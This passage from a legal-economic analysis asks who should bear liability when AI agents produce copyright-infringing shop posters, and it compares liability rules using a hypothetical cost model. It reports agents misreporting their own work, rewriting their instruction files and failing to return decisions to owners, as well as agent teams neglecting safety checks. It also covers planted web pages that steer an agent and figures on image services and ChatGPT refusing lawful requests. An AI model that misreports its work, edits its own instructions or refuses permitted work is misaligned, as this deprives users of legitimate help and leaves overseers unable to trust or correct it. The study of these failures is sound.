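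The study was designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are. The agents had few restrictions, and the researchers found that they rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to. Shapira and colleagues also judge that the agents could carry out small tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a decision back to their owners. If shop agents have the same weakness, a developer shouldn't count on them to notice that a picture needs a licence, and has to make stopping for approval a fixed step in the program.

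Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams had a worse safety record, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility: agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help.

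Suppose the poster agent is three agents, one that orders the picture, one that writes the listing and one that posts it. Each might leave the others to check the rights. The owner would not know, because commercial tools can already start sub-agents that work without the user confirming each one, as Mukherjee and Chang note. Only the developer, or a deployer that sets up the team, can assign that check to one of the agents.

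### What the records can show

Hugging Face had thousands of log entries but didn't know whose agent it was dealing with. A studio would know even less, because it usually starts with only the listing. Several other records may exist.

| Record | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's task | The developer or deployer, and often the owner | The company may delete it |
| The agent's request to the image service (a tool call) | The developer; the image service has the text it received | The image service can't see who chose the words |
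| Web pages the agent read | The developer, if it saves their text | The page may change or vanish later |
| Agent identifier, such as a label in web traffic or an account key | The image service or marketplace | One key may cover thousands of shops, and some agents carry no label |
| Output mark, such as information in the picture's file about the tool that made it | Anyone with the original file | A screenshot or conversion can remove it |
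| The listing and seller's account | The marketplace | Contains nothing about how the picture came about |

With the first three records, an investigator could tell the four variants apart:

1. If the owner's task names the character, the case is owner-named.
2. If neither the task nor the agent's request names it, the case is unnamed.
3. If only the request names it, and a page the agent had read told it to ask for the character, the case is planted.
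4. If only the request names it and no such page exists, the case is agent-named.

A developer that saves only the addresses of pages, and not their text, cannot tell the agent-named variant from the planted one, so it may lose its best evidence that a stranger was to blame.

Output marks and agent identifiers don't distinguish any of the variants from the others. They help earlier, when a studio can use them to find out which company to ask for the other records. The use of agent identifiers is still unsettled. Perplexity declined to label its shopping agent's traffic for Amazon, and the US standards institute NIST made agent identity a priority for new standards only in February 2026, as Shapira and colleagues note.

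An agent's own summary of its work can't replace these records, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often misreported what they had done. Those agents could also rewrite the files containing their instructions. A developer that allows this has to keep the old versions, or nobody will know what the agent's instructions were on the day it ordered the poster.

The developer holds most of the useful records, and outsiders see them on its terms. After the Hugging Face break-in, two staff of the evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Few copyright owners will get that kind of access without a lawsuit. If the shop owner runs a free agent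 on the shop's own computer, the owner holds most of the records and the developer may have none.

Kolt's test is who was able to prevent the harm. The table covers whether the poster was able to prevent it, and what each party could have foreseen and seen.

| Party | Could foresee | Could see | Could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (shop owner) | That agents sometimes make infringing choices, if the owner follows such tests | The task and the finished listing; the agent's request only if the product shows it | Naming a character without a licence; posting a famous character, if the product waits for approval; rarely an obscure drawing |
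| Agent developer | All four variants in general, but not which shop or character | The task, the request, the pages and the picture, if it logs them and somebody or something checks | Most agent-named and many planted cases; some unnamed ones, by screening the picture; posting without approval |
| Deployer (shop-software firm) | The same failures, if the developer passes on what it knows | The task and, depending on the set-up, the request | Use of an unfiltered image service; posting without approval, if it controls that setting |
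| Generation service | Characters appearing with or without a name in the prompt, at least since 2024 | The prompt, the picture and the paying account, but not the owner's task or licence | Many pictures of characters on its list, at the cost of some lawful ones; few pictures that copy little-known work |
| Hosting platform (marketplace) | That some sellers will list infringing goods | The listing and the seller's account, and perhaps an agent's label | Further spread after a scan or a notice, but not the making of the picture |

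## How each rule would change the way agents are designed

A developer can prevent many infringing posters that a shop owner would never notice, but it may not do so if someone else is liable for them. Economists judge a liability rule largely by what it leads people to do before any harm happens. For agents, that means whether a company adds a filter, requires approval, keeps records or refuses the job. A rule can change an agent's behaviour only through the people who build, sell and use it. Kolt adds that incentives and monitoring, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on software that acts quickly and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

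### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply comes from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book on the costs of accidents. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls the book the most important work on tort theory in fifty years. Because preventing accidents also costs money, Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and prevention. If the "cheapest cost avoider" has to pay for accidents, it will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to pay for, and pay for the rest.

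A court may not know which precaution is cheapest. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested that it ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court then doesn't have to make that comparison itself, as it does under Learned Hand's formula. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought their test covered the same practical considerations that had led another scholar to favour strict liability for hospitals and blood banks when transfusions gave patients hepatitis.

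In the poster case, the developer is best placed to compare picture filters, but only the owner knows whether the shop has a licence. So under the test, different parties may be responsible for different precautions within one job.

William Landes and Douglas Lichtman applied similar reasoning to copyright in 2003. They argued that the case for holding a company liable for its customers' copying is stronger when the copying does a lot of harm that suing the customers won't stop, and when the company can cheaply change its product without spoiling lawful uses. The case is weaker when those lawful uses are very valuable. Both later signed an economists' brief to the Supreme Court in *Grokster*, along with Arrow, Ayres and others.

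### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes posters for shops. Each job is worth $1,000 to the shop and earns the developer $10 in profit. Without precautions, 2% of the posters infringe copyright, and each of those does $10,000 of harm, so the average harm is $200 a job. Suppose also that copyright owners always sue and that courts award exactly the harm done.

| Precaution | Cost per job | Harm prevented per job | Worth it for society? |
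|---|---|---|---|
| The shop owner researches the picture's origin | $120 | $100 | No, it loses $20 |
| A basic filter cuts infringement from 2% to 0.5% | $5 | $150 | Yes, it gains $145 |
| A stricter filter cuts it further, to 0.2%, but wrongly refuses one job in twenty | $50 in lost lawful posters | A further $30 | No, it loses $20 |

The best design has only the basic filter. The filter costs $5 per job and leaves $50 of harm, for a total cost of $55, compared with $200 when nobody takes precautions.

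If the owner is liable and can afford to pay, the owner will want the filter, because it costs $5 and saves $150. The developer can sell it as an extra, and the result is the same as if the developer were liable. This assumes the owner knows how well the filter works, which few shop owners do. A developer also has less reason to protect the studio than the shop, because the shop can take its business elsewhere. In their economic analysis of platform liability, Spier and Van Loo (2025) similarly separate a platform's incentives to protect its participants from its incentives to protect bystanders.

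### Owners and developers who can't pay

If the owner has only $300 to lose, a 2% risk of losing it costs $6 a job on average, and the filter reduces that to $1.50. The $5 filter would save the owner only $4.50, so the owner won't buy it, although it would save the studio and everyone else $150.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that people who can't cover their full liability take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Under strict liability, those with very little money take no care at all.

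Shavell also shows that the problem is milder under negligence, as this example illustrates. If courts treated the basic filter as reasonable care, an owner who bought it would owe nothing. The owner would buy it because its $5 price is less than the $6 expected loss without it. Under negligence, the filter is worth buying once the owner has $250 at stake. Under strict liability, the owner needs more than $333 at stake, because the filter only makes a lawsuit less likely. Shavell treats care as effort, not money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how much that assumption matters. It makes no difference here, because $5 is small next to $300.

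Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem. Full cover would cost the owner at least $50 a job with the filter and $200 without it, mostly to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the studio. An owner whose expected loss without insurance is only $6 won't buy it. The law could require insurance, and an insurer that could verify the filter would then charge $150 less to an owner who used it. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if insurers can't observe what their customers do. The alternative is to let only people with enough assets take part, which may exclude people whose activity is worthwhile. A rule that only shops with $10,000 could use the agent would exclude the owner with $300, even though the poster is worth $1,000 and the filter would reduce its expected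 harm to $50.

Making the developer liable helps only if the developer can pay for the harm, and an agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of jobs. Over 10,000 jobs, the unfiltered agent would do $2 million of harm and the filtered one $500,000. A developer with $100,000 would lose everything either way, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on filtering. When the developer is small, making the image service liable is more likely to get a filter installed.

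### Why a liable company refuses too much

A strictly liable developer that can pay damages has the opposite fault and filters too much. Moving from the basic filter to the stricter one saves it another $30 a job in damages. The stricter filter wrongly refuses one job in twenty, which costs the developer only its $10 profit on each, or an average of 50 cents a job. The developer therefore adopts it, even though shops lose an average of $50 a job in posters they could lawfully have had.

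Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, explained this problem for internet service providers. In his example, a website owner posts photographs worth 200 each, and one in ten is an infringing copy that does harm of 1,000. Two screening systems each cost 20 per photograph. One catches half of the infringing copies and removes nothing lawful. The other catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful photographs. An owner who hosts the site at home would choose the first system, which leaves a net gain of 120 per photograph, against 110 with the second. A hosting company that charges a flat fee doesn't share in the value of the photographs, so it considers only screening costs and damages. These total 70 per photograph with the first system and 60 with the second, so it chooses the second.

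A formal model on The Laboratorium (2023), a law and technology blog, describes the same choice for single items. A platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and can remove it, leave it up, or pay to investigate. If the poster agent's filter gave such a probability, and an infringing poster had no lawful value, the best rule would be to refuse a poster only when the risk exceeded about 9%. A strictly liable developer earning $10 a job would refuse anything above a 0.1% risk. The agent's developer can investigate at little cost by asking the owner about a licence.

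Competition can reduce overblocking if shops leave after a wrongful refusal. In the example, the developer would reject the stricter filter only if each refusal cost it $600 in future profit, rather than $10. Hamdani doubts that competition is usually that strong. Customers rarely know how strictly a service screens, they choose it mostly for other reasons, and switching takes effort.

Lower damages alone wouldn't work. With a profit of $10 a job, any award large enough to make the developer buy a filter would make it buy the stricter one. Hamdani proposes combining lower damages with giving the developer a share of the customer's revenue. If the developer earned 10% of the poster's value, or $100, and paid 10% of the harm, or $1,000, the stricter filter would save it $3 a job and cost it $5. The basic filter would save it $15 and also cost $5, so the developer would correctly choose the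 basic one. Hamdani suggests this approach for auction sites, whose fees rise with the sale price. A marketplace that takes a commission on the shop's posters is in a similar position.

Refusals also do less harm when the agent can order another picture. If it could complete more than 40% of the wrongly refused jobs this way, the stricter filter would be worth having. The remaining losses would fall mainly on shops that need a particular character and are legally allowed to use it. Hamdani also suggests requiring services to tell customers immediately when they block something. An agent would then tell its owner about the refusal instead of quietly substituting a different poster, and the owner could produce a licence.

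### The other rules in the example

If the image service is liable, it faces the same choice as the developer, but it may earn only a few cents per picture, so refusing a request costs it even less.

Sharing liability works well for cheap precautions. If the developer owes half the harm, the $5 basic filter saves it $75, and even a 4% share would be enough to make a filter worth buying. But the developer would still adopt the stricter filter. Sharing also works badly for expensive precautions. A precaution that cost $100 and prevented $150 of harm would be worth taking, but a party that owed half the harm would save only $75 and wouldn't take it. Sharing can also lead the developer and the image service to each buy the same filter.

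Under a negligence standard that required the basic filter, a developer that installed it would have met its duty and would gain nothing from the stricter one. This gives the best design if the standard is clear. But if the developer saw more than a 1% chance that a court would find the basic filter inadequate, it would install the stricter one. Hamdani expects this kind of overcompliance from companies that don't share in their customers' gains, and suggests lower damages to reduce it. Regulators could make the standard more certain by writing it in advance, but their rules might be out of date before a court applied them.

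*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* offers a clearer standard for copyright. The model's provider would pay for an infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in its training data, whatever the user had done. A film character that appears in thousands of training images would clearly count. A court could decide whether a work appeared too often as a question of fact. Providers would also have a reason to remove duplicates before training. But they would need carefully cleaned data and a training method that limits the influence of any single item.

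Under Goodyear's notice-and-revision rule, the developer would owe nothing until a studio complained, so it would have no reason to pay for the filter before then. After a complaint, it would block the reported character, but the next studio would still have to find a poster that infringed its own rights and complain about it.

| Who is liable | What gets installed | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|
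| User who can pay and knows about the filter | Basic filter | $55 |
| User with $300 | Nothing | $200 |
| Developer or image service that can pay, strictly | Stricter filter | $75 |
| User and developer, half each | Stricter filter | $75 |
| Developer, for negligence, with a clear standard | Basic filter | $55 |
| Developer, after notice only | Nothing at first, then a block on each reported character | $200, falling with each notice |
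| Nobody without intent, as under *Cox*, and no other ground of liability | Nothing | $200 |

In this example, overblocking is a much smaller problem than having no filter. But if the stricter filter wrongly refused more than 17.5% of jobs, shops would lose so much that having no filter would be better.

### Evidence of overblocking

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five image services refused lawful requests that looked risky. Its copyright prompts concerned protected material but asked for uses the researchers considered permissible, such as educational ones. The researchers also wrote a matching set of prompts that a service should refuse.

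| Service | Lawful copyright prompts refused | Unlawful copyright prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT's website | 47% | 72% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the interface for programmers | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model twice, with very different results. They suspect that OpenAI applied the same filters more strictly on the website because the general public uses it. The stricter policy caught about twice as many unlawful requests but also refused more than eight times as many lawful ones. Across all the kinds of content they tested, services that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

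The researchers deliberately tested hard cases by keeping only prompts that another model had tended to refuse, so the 47% isn't the website's refusal rate for ordinary requests. A language model decided which prompts were lawful, although people checked a sample. The services tested are also old by now. The results support the theory that strictness burdens lawful users, but they can't show whether any service has passed a break-even point like the 17.5% in the example.

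In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing to write in the style of named authors. The Next Web (2026) reports that an audit published on 15 July found it refusing for living authors but not for dead ones. By 27 July it refused for both. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Engadget) describes a similar result from a test with Agatha Christie. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win sorry ChatGPT won't help you write like Hemingway anymore*, notes that the refusals cover writers who have been dead for decades. Copyright protects what an author wrote and not the author's style, so most of these requests were probably lawful. OpenAI made the change quietly, and it isn't clear that any particular lawsuit caused it. The change came four months after *Cox*, so at least one company was tightening its rules when contributory liability had become less of a threat.

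Some changes did follow legal pressure. The band Metallica sued Yale University in April 2000 over students' use of Napster, and Hamdani recounts that Yale blocked the service immediately afterwards. In a survey of fifty universities that year, 34% had blocked it. Once the press covered the issue, universities began refusing the music industry's requests, so the fear of bad publicity limited the overblocking. More recently, Google's image tools started refusing prompts for Disney characters after a letter from Disney's lawyers. According to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*, Disney had also signed a $1 billion deal licensing its characters to OpenAI for its video generator Sora. If filters are common, a service can advertise its licence, which gives studios a reason to threaten some services while licensing others.

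Evidence from social media is harder to use. The EU makes large platforms state whether they removed a post because it was illegal or because it broke their own terms. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that more than 99% of the stated reasons cite the platform's terms, since platforms don't have to assess whether each post is legal, so these records can't show how many lawful posts the platforms removed. A similar requirement for agents would be more useful if it made developers record whether the owner had claimed a licence before the agent refused.

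### Rules that reward not looking

A filter that checks pictures also produces a record of what the company knew. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, decided before *Cox*, the court treated the company's guardrails as plausible evidence that it knew about infringement. A developer that had no filter would have been harder to sue. Hamdani predicted this problem with rules that depend on knowledge. Because a company that doesn't investigate isn't liable, these rules avoid overblocking but also discourage investigation. He would use them only alongside a duty to monitor.

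Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In a brief in Viacom's suit against YouTube, Spitzer (2010) argued on economic grounds that someone who works to stay ignorant should be treated as having the knowledge they avoided. This rule works better against a company that turned off a warning system than against one that never built one, because not buying a $5 filter looks like ordinary cost-saving.

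After *Cox*, developers no longer risk contributory liability by looking for infringement, but a general-purpose developer can also ignore what it finds. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes the decision. He expects AI developers to avoid contributory liability when users choose to make infringing content with a tool that nobody designed or marketed for the purpose, and he worries that wider liability would discourage useful technology. His argument is strong for the poster whose character the owner named, but weaker when the agent or the image service picked the character. He wants the main responsibility to fall on users who break the law, and the user in that case asked only for science fiction.

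Developers still have some reasons to filter. The US Copyright Office said in May 2025 that working guardrails support a fair-use defence for training a model, a point *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) discusses. This gives the company that trains the image model a reason to screen its output, but gives little reason to a developer that only calls the model. The same paper shows that further training can make language models repeat copyrighted books word for word, so guardrails may hide what a model has memorised without removing it.

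Knowledge still matters for direct infringers, because wilful infringement carries higher statutory damages. An image service that fears a court will find that it makes the copies may therefore still prefer not to know about infringement. A better rule would count a working filter in the company's favour and an ignored alert against it. Courts could count ignored alerts much more easily if the law also required companies to keep a record of them.

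### Moving the request to the user's computer

Perplexity won in the Ninth Circuit largely because its shopping agent's requests to Amazon came from the user's browser, not from Perplexity's servers. If copyright courts adopted a similar test, developers could cheaply avoid liability by changing where requests are sent from. Suppose sending the picture request from the shop's computer cost $1 a job and made the owner solely liable. The developer would choose that over the filter, which would cost it $5 and still leave it with $50 in expected damages. The request would be the same and 2% of the posters would still infringe, but the only defendant would be the owner, who has $300.

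Running an agent locally has advantages, such as keeping the shop's passwords and documents off the developer's servers. But it can make the agent harder to supervise, since the developer can't be sure that the owner has installed the latest filter. A liability rule shouldn't accidentally give developers an incentive to choose local agents over hosted ones, or the reverse. The control test in vicarious liability creates a similar incentive.

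Courts could avoid this by asking who chose the agent's tools and default settings, and who can change them, wherever the software runs. A developer that ships a local agent without a filter has still made a design choice. A developer that publishes free software and can't update it has much less control, and courts would consider that too.

### Which features each rule rewards

The features that matter most for agents that make and post content are a confirmation step before publishing, checks on a picture's origin and licence, logs, and limits on what the agent can spend or post without asking.

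| Rule | Confirmation before publishing | Provenance checks | Logs | Spending and posting limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User strictly liable | Developers offer it, partly because a click helps to show that the owner published | Only users with money at stake will pay for them | Useful for recovering money from the developer | Users with money at stake want them |
| Developer strictly liable | Added where it prevents enough harm to justify the delay | Strongly rewarded, with a risk of overblocking | Useful for finding faults and recovering from others | Strongly rewarded, because every post carries a risk |
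| Image service strictly liable | Outside its control | Rewarded as picture filters, but without knowledge of the shop's licence | Prompts and pictures only | Caps on requests from one account |
| Liability shared by fault | Rewarded, and useful for shifting blame | Rewarded if the developer's share is large enough | Valuable to careful parties; careless ones would rather have none | Rewarded if a court counts them as care |
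| Negligence | Rewarded if the standard requires it | Rewarded up to the standard | Rewarded as proof of compliance | Rewarded only if the standard requires them |
| Notice-and-revision | Little effect | Only for reported works | Useful for finding similar pictures after a notice | Little effect |
| Intent only | Little effect | Little effect | No longer risky, but not rewarded | Little effect |

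Asking the owner to confirm can protect the developer more than the studio. Suppose a quick look at the picture takes $1 worth of the owner's time and catches one infringing poster in ten. Looking prevents $20 of harm without a filter and $5 with the basic one, so it is worth doing. But the owner with $300 gains only 60 cents by looking, and will probably click "publish" without checking. If the click makes the owner liable, a developer may ask for approval at every step, which trains owners to approve without reading. A court that wanted useful confirmations would ask whether the agent had shown the owner something worth checking, such as a match with a known character.

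Notice-and-revision gives an image service a reason not to put its identifying mark in a picture's file unless the law requires one, because a studio could use the mark to find out where to complain.

Lior argues that only strict liability gives a careful company a reason to cut back on a risky activity, and posting limits are an example. A strictly liable developer pays for the $50 of harm per job that the filter doesn't prevent, so it gains by stopping the agent from putting one doubtful picture into forty listings. Under negligence, it would have that reason only if a court or regulator made the limit part of the legal standard. Spending limits need more care, because a limit low enough to stop the agent from ordering a thousand infringing posters could also stop it from buying the licence.
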